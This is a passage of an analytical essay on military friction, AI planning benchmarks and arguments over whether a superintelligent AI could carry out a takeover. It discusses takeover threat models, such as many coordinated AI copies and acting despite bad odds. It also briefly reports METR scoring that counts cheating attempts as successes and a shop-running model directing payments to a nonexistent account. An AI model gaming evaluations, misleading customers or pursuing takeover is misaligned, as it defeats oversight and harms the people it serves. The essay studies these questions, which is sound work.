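| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor | None | 40 |
| Full technology, but a straggling formation | Poor | None | More than 25 |

Correcting either Iraqi mistake alone made little difference, but correcting both raised American losses from two vehicles to almost 50. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its crew sees a target. The American gunners had better sights and could see through the sandstorm, but they would have had nothing to shoot at until they were close enough for the Iraqis to see them too.

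It also depended on how well the Americans used the sights. When their vehicles arrived in a straggling line instead of together, the Americans lost more than ten times as many of them, with the same equipment and against the same careless enemy.

The simulation assumes that all troops perform as well as Americans unless somebody programs in a mistake, as Biddle explained the following year in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). The run with almost 50 losses therefore shows what American-quality crews could have done with Iraqi tanks, and the real Iraqis would have needed to fix much more than two mistakes. Biddle has some support from the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where a resident opposing force with simulated Soviet-designed tanks almost always beats visiting units with the newest American ones, although the residents fight there all the time and know the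 ground.

Daryl Press, one of Biddle's critics, argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough for a rout. He pointed to the Burqan oil field, where US Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle replied that the Marines were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. The two were partly answering different questions, since Press wanted to explain why the victory was one-sided and Biddle why coalition losses were unprecedentedly low. Press could be right that the coalition would have won easily without its best sensors, but the war would then be weaker evidence for Owens, because the sensors wouldn't have been needed.

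### Millennium Challenge, 2002

In the summer of 2002, the American military tested ideas like Owens's in an exercise called Millennium Challenge, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives a full account based on interviews with most of the senior officials. In the scenario, set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 played the United States, with sensors and weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to own until later. A Red team of 90, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

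Blue issued an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences in five or ten minutes. Zenko reports 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, while Just Security puts the number at 16.

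The exercise's commander had the sunken ships refloated because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise a landing within a 36-hour window. The controllers later forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft and ordered it to put its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command after six days. The 752-page official report eventually admitted that the controllers had scripted the ending to ensure a Blue victory.

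According to Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship, and based the figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". The report also says that a flaw in the simulation had helped Red by preventing some of Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When an expert removed all the hits by such missiles, only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*.

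The rules also made Blue's fleet easier to attack. Blue's ships began the exercise inside the Gulf because the controllers had not let Red interfere with their arrival. Van Riper complained that this kept him from mining their route, but it also put the fleet within range of his missiles without its commander having to decide whether to bring it there.

Because the controllers fixed the result, we can't use the exercise to estimate how often a better-informed side would win. But its opening shows how such a side can be surprised. Blue's sensors were designed to find military forces, and Van Riper hid part of his attack among merchant ships. According to the official report, Blue had also kept to well-known American tactics, which made it predictable.

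### Iraq in 2003, and the front in Ukraine

The invasion of Iraq the following spring tested the American networks in a real war. Headquarters could follow many of their own units on digital maps, but the units in front often knew little about the enemy. On 2 April 2003, a battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone captured a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad, which the planners called Objective Peach. Marcone later told the journalist David Talbot that he had received only one useful warning, an intercepted message that one Iraqi brigade was on its way. Three brigades attacked that night, by his account, but the battalion held the bridge.

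The Americans at Objective Peach faced serious uncertainty but won thanks to better tanks, training and air support. McMaster had benefited from superior sights at 73 Easting, but in his research paper *Crack in the Foundation* (2003), dated four days after the fight at the bridge, he called it an "unfounded assumption" that information technology would lift the fog of war.

Information helped even less with the war's political aim, because sensors could not correct a mismatch between ends and means. Watts called the American performance in the main fighting exemplary, but a year later he doubted whether the United States would get the stable and somewhat democratic Iraq it wanted. He saw such a mismatch as a kind of friction too.

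The war in Ukraine is a different case, because both armies watch the front with drones almost constantly and neither sees far more than the other. Large groups of vehicles near the front come under attack so quickly that soldiers often move on foot in twos and threes, which makes supply, relief and evacuation slow and dangerous. More information has increased friction, because each side uses what it sees to obstruct the other. This fits Gardner's point that technology removes some friction and adds more elsewhere.

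Surprise also remains possible. In August 2024, Ukraine sent thousands of soldiers into Russia's Kursk region before the Russians could react, even though drones and satellites were monitoring the border. Russia saw that troops were nearby but misjudged their purpose, much as Israel had in 1973. In November 2025, Russian soldiers entered the city of Pokrovsk under cover of literal fog, which had worried Clausewitz and now blocked the view of Ukrainian drones.

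### AI-assisted targeting and the data it needs

Global Democracy Coalition's *The Fog of AI War* observes that artificial intelligence is the latest technology people have expected to lift the fog of war. Software can search images, intercepted calls and location records for targets far faster than any staff of analysts, but it also passes on errors in that data faster.

Stale data caused disasters before anyone used AI for this work. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs hit the building they were aimed at, but officers had the wrong location for their intended target, and the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address.

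In 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army had accepted it after a sample check suggested it was right about 90% of the time. Some also described strikes on houses that the suspect had already left, because nobody had confirmed his location just before the attack. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a better model might mark fewer of the wrong people, but the army would still need more recent information to know whether a suspect was home.

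Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studies military technology, argues that such problems are hard to avoid because AI depends on institutions and data that war disrupts. A company that uses AI to predict deliveries has steady records, agreed categories and a clear measure of success, and laws and markets keep those conditions fairly stable. In war, the enemy hides, feeds in false data and destroys the systems that collect it, while commanders may disagree about the aim. If he is right, AI should help most with orderly work such as maintenance and supply, and least with decisions about a thinking opponent.

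*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) goes further, arguing that AI can't reliably complement human judgement in command, let alone replace it, partly because its predictions get worse where data are sparse, biased or manipulated. (The OODA loop is John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.) The article treats AI mainly as software that finds statistical patterns, which makes it a poor guide to what later systems can do. The point about data holds up better, because a human analyst given an old address would also send the bomb to the wrong building. But an analyst may also notice that the address looks odd and ask someone to check. Lindsay's argument doesn't settle whether AI reasons well enough to do this as well as people do.

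### Why these wars say little about cognitive ability

The armies in these wars differed in what they could see and how well their soldiers had trained. The wars were not a controlled test of what a much better thinker in command could achieve. Simulations of 73 Easting varied the sights, the control of the air, the Iraqi preparations and the American formation, but not how well either commander reasoned. A brilliant Iraqi general might have ordered his tanks dug in and his outposts to report every few minutes, but he would still have needed crews who could carry out those orders well.

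Millennium Challenge comes closest to a contest between planners. Van Riper had a quarter as many staff as Blue and no access to its information, and followed events partly through a fictional news channel. He won the opening battle by working out what Blue would do and using a method it hadn't prepared for. That suggests good planning can make up for a large disadvantage in information. But it was one battle, in a simulation, and he knew American tactics from a long career in the Marines.

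In the air combat trials, pilots in large fights often had enough information to divide up their targets but could not keep track of everything in the few seconds available. This suggests that a planner that thought faster could have done better with the same sensors. The success of the data link, which did some of the tracking for the pilots, supports that conclusion.

The coalition's failure to find Iraq's nuclear sites is harder to assign to either cause. A better analyst might have worked out more of the programme from Iraq's purchases abroad. But Iraq had disguised those purchases through middlemen and front companies, and international inspectors pieced the programme together only after the war, when they could visit the sites.

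## Tests of AI systems under hidden information, chance and long tasks

Tests of AI systems come closer than any war to isolating the effect of a better planner, because researchers can give a stronger and a weaker player the same information and forces.

### Games that hide information

A chess program can search ahead from a position that both players see. In poker, the best move depends on cards the program can't see and on what its opponent believes about the program's cards. If the program bets heavily only with strong hands, a good opponent will notice and fold, so it has to bluff sometimes, and unpredictably. Programs usually learn to do this by *self-play*, playing copies of themselves a vast number of times and gradually favouring whatever works. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over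 120,000 hands.

The board game Stratego has far more hidden information. Each player has 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays secret until it meets an enemy piece. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned entirely by self-play and reached the top three on Gravon, a platform where human experts play. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), no program matched the best human players until Ataraxos, which also searches for good moves during the game. The same methods produced, at low cost, the first superhuman player of Barrage Stratego, a variant with fewer pieces.

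In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presented Obscuro, a program significantly stronger than the best earlier one and than human players, including the world's best.

Generals.io is probably the game closest to a military campaign. Two players expand across a mostly hidden map in real time and try to capture each other's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days on four graphics chips. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

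These programs all have the same kind of limited view as their opponents and use it better, so the results are good evidence that reasoning alone can produce a large advantage in *relative friction*. Generals.io is slightly weaker evidence than the turn-based games because it is played in real time, which gives a machine that never gets distracted an advantage even if its strategy is no better.

The agent still lost 26% of its games against one of those two humans and 36% against the other. Some losses may have come from bad luck with what the map hid and others from poor play, but the scores don't show which were which. A player who wins 74% of its games has a 40% chance of winning three in a row and a 5% chance of winning ten in a row. So an agent with superhuman skill in each contest can still have a poor chance of completing a plan that requires many such wins, though few real plans involve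 facing one of the world's best opponents at every stage.

Games also leave out much of what makes war difficult. A Stratego player doesn't know where the enemy's strongest piece is, but knows which pieces the enemy has and what each can do. In the Millennium Challenge exercise, by contrast, Van Riper surprised the fleet by attacking from merchant ships, which the other side wasn't watching for. A player's orders in a game also always take effect immediately, so the player faces hidden information and a hostile opponent but no friction within its own forces.

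Games also allow far better practice. Straka and colleagues built a simulator that uses the actual game's rules and can produce more than 40 million frames a second. A machine planning a raid could practise in simulation any number of times, but if the simulation left out the solid walls, as the SEALs' copy of the Abbottabad compound did, more practice wouldn't reveal the omission.

### METR's time horizon

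Games are short compared with many real projects. The best-known measure of how AI systems handle longer work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to do a task of that length.

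AI time horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

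The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

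How cheating is scored makes a bigger difference. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's June estimate for the model was 11.3 hours if attempts classified as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lower figure is more relevant to a military plan, because satisfying an automatic scorer wouldn't accomplish a real mission such as getting people out of Tehran.

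### The half-life model

Someone who needs better than even odds has to know how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. Success then halves with each further fixed length of task, as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

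*S*(*t*) = (½)^(*t*/*T*)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* is

*t* = *T* × ln *p* / ln ½

For 80% reliability, this gives 0.223/0.693, or about 0.32 *T*, and for 99%, 0.01005/0.693, or about 0.015 *T*. An agent with a one-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 19 minutes and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. The model amounts to multiplying the chances of success at many small stages, where failure at any one ends the attempt.

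The model fitted the early data fairly well. METR's first estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, were 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives revised estimates of about 55 and 20 minutes, which raise the ratio to 0.36.

It fits less well now. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates in February 2026 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, a ratio of only 0.07. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations the next month, which probably raised that ratio, but hardly to 0.32. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had already abandoned the constant rate that February, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton added a second number, *k*, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

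*S*(*t*) = (½)^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the original model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference matters most when a plan needs high reliability. Here are the two models for an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

| Required chance of success | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
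|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

For tasks longer than the horizon, the newer model predicts a higher chance of success than a constant failure rate would. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, the agent's predicted chance is 6%, compared with 0.1% under a constant rate. A person with the same horizon would have about a 20% chance. People's chances of success therefore seem to fall less than agents' between medium and very long tasks.

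The bottom rows of the table are only rough estimates. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Ord points out that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long.

Even so, the growth in *T* implies that agents may not stay unreliable. If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months. With *k* at 0.6, that would take about three years.

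### Why the agents fail

The falling failure rate in METR's curves suggests, but can't establish, that agents become safer as they progress, perhaps because they recover from mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same kind of curve can come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise during each task, as long as tasks differ in difficulty. For example, half of all tasks might contain something the agent handles very badly, so that it usually fails early, while the other half have a low, constant failure rate. As tasks get longer, nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier half, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

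METR looked at GPT-5's repeated attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. At this length, GPT-5 therefore failed more because there were tasks it couldn't do than because of bad luck along the way.

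A second attempt may not help, because ten copies of one model may all fail from a *common cause*, a weakness in the model itself. A more capable model might remove that weakness completely, but it could not remove failures caused by pure chance.

Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder when it belongs to a longer task. Each problem was a chain of arithmetic steps, and at each step the model multiplied the last result by one number and added another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains of 24 steps and 100 chains of 48 steps that began with the same 24, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the chain ended there, but in 573 (72%) when the chain continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

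Much of the decline seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers the models had to read. Both models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the effect may not be the same size in stronger models. But multiplying out these two models' per-step reliability on short chains would have overestimated their reliability on long ones.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, much as Clausewitz's traveller lost time at one station after another. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that answered without first reasoning at length. When Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable even at the hundredth turn. At least some accumulation of error therefore comes from a weakness in how the planner thinks, and a better method reduces it.

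### Messy work, shops and office tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and Ord notes that they involve no other agents and few limits on resources. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, three people rated the tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. Success tended to be lowest on tasks that were both long and messy. According to the study, this result may exaggerate the effect of messiness, because the raters had picked features they thought would trouble the models of the day.

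Newer models still struggle with tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding success that a computer can confirm, so they have less to train on where success is vague or takes years to appear, as when a strategist judges whether a population will rebel.

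An AI running a business also has to deal with customers who may be trying to take advantage of it. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered messages, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist.

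In a second trial, which Anthropic described that December, newer models ran the shop with better records and had to follow procedures such as checking costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but Anthropic's employees could still trick the models. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give goods away, and it lost more than $1,000.

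The bookkeeping errors went away first, but Anthropic changed the models and the procedures together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The manipulation was harder to stop because customers kept inventing new stories. Both trials used models that are now more than a year old. A model that could already write good software failed under ordinary commercial friction, but today's models could well do better.

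In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a test of six models on office tasks drawn from the group's own research. Staff graded the results by hand, and on every task all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, though.

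The models' specific failings are more informative than the averages. In the research tasks, Hong found that the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that doesn't notice its work is poor won't redo it, however much time it has, which is a serious handicap in any plan that relies on retries. But one organisation's tasks and standards are a narrow basis for judging work in general, and a model can fall short of a good employee and still be useful.

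### Forecasting

Forecasting tests a different part of planning, judging how likely events are. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question.

| Round | Bots' score against the professionals, in points per question |
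|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be several points better. But the bots had been 20 points behind a year earlier, a gap far too large to blame on chance. The result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals.

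Other contests also suggest that AI systems are close to the best human forecasters. In the Metaculus Cup reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026, people took the top two places and a bot came third. AI systems took the top two places in the next cup, which ended in September. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about a separate benchmark, where superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. But Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, says in *Not So Fast*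 that it hasn't found models equal to its superforecasters in its work for clients, though its sample is small.

Parity could mean that both people and machines have run into a limit set by the world. Suppose that the best probability anyone could give an event from the available information is *q*, and a forecaster gives *f*. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is

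(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Better reasoning reduces only the first term. If *q* is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the average error is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A perfect reasoner with the same information would still have an average error of 0.21. Some of the remaining uncertainty may come from chaos, as with weather weeks ahead, and some from decisions people haven't yet made.

Two forecasters with equal scores may both be close to this limit or equally far above it. There is some evidence that the bots haven't reached it. Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in the summer round, though luck influences such rankings. Pools of forecasters also tend to beat most of their members, which they couldn't do if every member were at the limit.

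The bots may also have stopped near human level because they learn from human forecasts. A bot that mostly copies the crowd would stop improving once it matched the crowd, even if the events could be predicted much more accurately. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market prices has to change its forecast whenever the market moves. It gives the example of superforecasters who barely changed their forecasts about the Federal Reserve after dramatic news, and were right.

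Bots gained almost 19 points in about a year, so they are more likely to be on their way past humans than at a hard limit that happens to match the level of ten professionals. One further round with a margin of six points can't show that they have levelled off. If the bots pull ahead over the next few rounds, the size of their eventual lead will roughly measure how much of the professionals' error came from reasoning. That lead would still apply only to forecasting events that the forecasters can't influence, using mostly public information.

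## Whether a far more capable planner would face less friction

Writers on AI takeover rarely dispute that human plans go wrong, but they disagree about why, and so about whether a much better planner's plans would too. Some think friction would hinder any planner that has to work through people, laboratories and factories. Others blame most friction on human slowness and error, or think it hardly matters because the defenders would also suffer from it. Some doubt that military history is relevant at all.

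### Plans that depend on other people

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus complains that only the humans face friction in stories of AI takeover. The machine in these stories has no body and depends on people for everything, yet people reliably do what it wants. Elkus thinks other people, including those on one's own side, are the greatest source of friction.

His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and relied on his secret services to learn who would fight, line up collaborators and stir up unrest. Informants, spies and senior officers each passed on what the next person up wanted to hear, and nobody had the power to contradict Putin. He went to war with badly wrong beliefs about whether Ukrainians would resist.

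A better reasoner might have discounted reports from frightened subordinates, or taken care not to frighten them. But it would still have needed someone in Ukraine to tell it the truth. Elkus adds that people adapt when a machine manages them. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trigger price surges in the software that directs their work, and much of the data a machine might learn from comes from fake users and fake clicks. People would also have their own AI systems.

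Elkus's other large example is weaker. He points out that America's public health agencies and universities, despite their combined brainpower, couldn't get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. That task required nearly everybody to cooperate, whereas some plans need only a few helpers. The Bay of Pigs plan needed a large part of the Cuban population to support it, while Operation Eagle Claw needed a handful of agents with trucks. Elkus concedes that none of his objections "decisively refute" takeover scenarios.

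Francis Fukuyama argues in Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that we already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but a particular city lacks a plan for putting one in place. Extra cognitive ability helps little with such a problem if it only produces better designs. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, makes a similar argument about politics. He argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but doubts that training AI systems to write code will produce them.

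The fact that physicists don't rule is limited evidence about a far more capable planner, though, because it compares humans with one another. The gap in ability between a physicist and a president may be tiny compared with the gap between either of them and the planner in a takeover scenario.

There may also be a limit on how well anyone can predict people. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) cites evidence that some brain activity is chaotic, with small errors growing large in less than a second. If that activity affects behavior, even a perfect copy of a person's brain would soon behave differently from the original, so nobody could rehearse a conversation on the copy and expect the same answers. Statistical predictions might still work. People predict each other fairly well by imagining themselves in the other's place, which could be harder for a machine that doesn't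 think the way people do.

But a persuader doesn't need an exact forecast, because he can listen to each reply and adjust. AI Impacts thinks the ceiling on persuasion may well be fairly low, but it had not looked at the most effective brainwashing that humans have achieved, which is the obvious check.

### Experiments and factories

A planner that needs new technology also faces friction from the physical world. *Contra EY*, a 2022 forum post replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that inventions require trial and error, and that an AI would depend on people to carry it out. The post estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

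The estimate is based on how long people took to develop new technologies. Moderna made the first batch of its Covid-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but 36 years after researchers first synthesised messenger RNA, the kind of molecule the vaccine uses. On this view, the 45 days measure how fast people can apply a mature technology, and the 36 years measure how long it takes to create one.

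Thirty-six years is a poor estimate of the minimum, however, because for much of that time few people worked on messenger RNA vaccines and money was short. The point about factories is more convincing. Even a highly automated factory makes a specific set of products, needs physical changes to make others, and relies on people to bring in materials and test what comes out. A more capable planner could order a better computer chip but would still have to wait about 14 to 24 weeks for it to pass through the production line.

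The post also points out that an AI running on human-made hardware needs the people who keep the power stations and supply chains working, which gives it a reason not to harm them early. This is a better argument against sudden extinction than against takeover, since an AI could rule people while still depending on them.

### Friction as human slowness and error

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take up the need for trial and error in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that even brilliant thinkers must sometimes wait for results, and illustrate this with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours riding to the shop and back on a horse, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, so the whole trip is only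 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If half of a project's time is spent thinking and the other half waiting for things to happen, thinking 100 times faster makes the project slightly less than twice as fast.

They answer that a good thinker can shorten the wait by working on whatever is causing it. Existing data may already contain the answer. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory on new observations during the 1919 eclipse. A thinker may also find a quicker test, run many tests at once, or build something that works however the uncertain fact turns out. For example, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the designers of GPS satellites provided one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that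 didn't.

These are real ways to save time, but the examples are favourable. Planets follow simple laws and don't react to astronomers. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, whose scientists improved their methods so much that they mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The project still finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. They also mention space probes, which engineers get to work the first time by taking enormous care, but these engineers don't face an opponent trying to make the probe fail.

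Making plans that work whether or not a problem occurs applies most directly to the failures in Iran, where guide aircraft would have helped the helicopters if there was dust and done little harm if there wasn't.

In *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Compagnoni (2023) goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares and uses Clausewitz's own terms. He expects a superintelligent machine to adjust to events at once, pursue its aim relentlessly and suffer "no friction compared to humans". He accepts one of the limits Barry Watts described, that nonlinear dynamics rule out perfect knowledge. He also thinks a human enemy might force the machine to react to decisions that make no sense.

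Compagnoni is right that a machine would escape several sources of friction, such as panic and lack of sleep. Whether it would also escape the others depends on the operation. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* millions of copies of a powerful model working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that they may be limited by how fast the physical world responds. That speed would have helped the pilots in the air combat trials, who had seconds to divide up their targets. It would have helped less at Desert One, where the commanders had time to think but lacked reports from their own helicopters.

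A related dispute is whether cognitive ability matters less for long plans. AI Impacts describes an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that detailed reasoning is most useful over short periods and gives way to rules of thumb over long ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, people advised by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligent AI.

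AI Impacts doubts this. Good rules of thumb are themselves hard to find, and the Swedish pattern could arise because leaders also need charisma, which may come at the expense of other abilities. AI Impacts concludes that chaos makes the advantage smaller than one might expect but not close to zero. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that even slight differences in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns, partly because small gains at each stage of a long plan compound.

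### Numbers, and the defenders' friction

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He wrote that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more copies.

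Karnofsky's point fits the idea of relative friction well, though he doesn't put it in those terms. A side that greatly outnumbers its opponent can waste effort, lose whole units and still win. The Americans in Caracas and Iran in 2026 overcame breakdowns partly because they had so many aircraft. Patel also thinks large numbers matter more than one outstanding mind. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build an empire.

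Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems all coordinate against humanity, and most of the dispute is about that assumption. Having many AI systems would also help more in an open contest than in a secret one. Each person added to a human plot is another possible informer. AI copies that share an aim are less likely to betray one another, but people watching them have more to notice when there is more activity.

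Defenders also face a lot of friction. All the problems Elkus attributes to human beings, such as bad information, quarrels and wishful thinking, also affect the governments that would have to respond. In most of the surprise attacks Watts studied, friction affected the defenders more, though a single lucky discovery can still end a secret plan.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but isn't sure they would help. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people avoid isolated, doomed attacks but start fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning together. The comparison challenges the idea that friction would cause a series of failed takeovers before a successful one. A planner that judged its chances well would make few hopeless attempts, so the absence of such attempts would be poor evidence of safety. But a planner that expected its position to get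 worse might act despite bad odds, as the CIA did in 1961 while Soviet arms were reaching Castro. Weaker AI systems might also misjudge their chances and be caught. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats both what happens before the first superhuman system and whether a takeover would succeed as open questions.

### Whether human operations are the right comparison

All these arguments draw on examples from human affairs, which some writers think is a mistake. Compagnoni discusses the *singularity*, Vernor Vinge's word for the arrival of machines so far beyond us that the past stops being a guide. Compagnoni points out that this idea, though usually raised as a reason for alarm, undermines every confident forecast. If nobody can know what the new situation will be like, nobody can conclude that it will destroy us.

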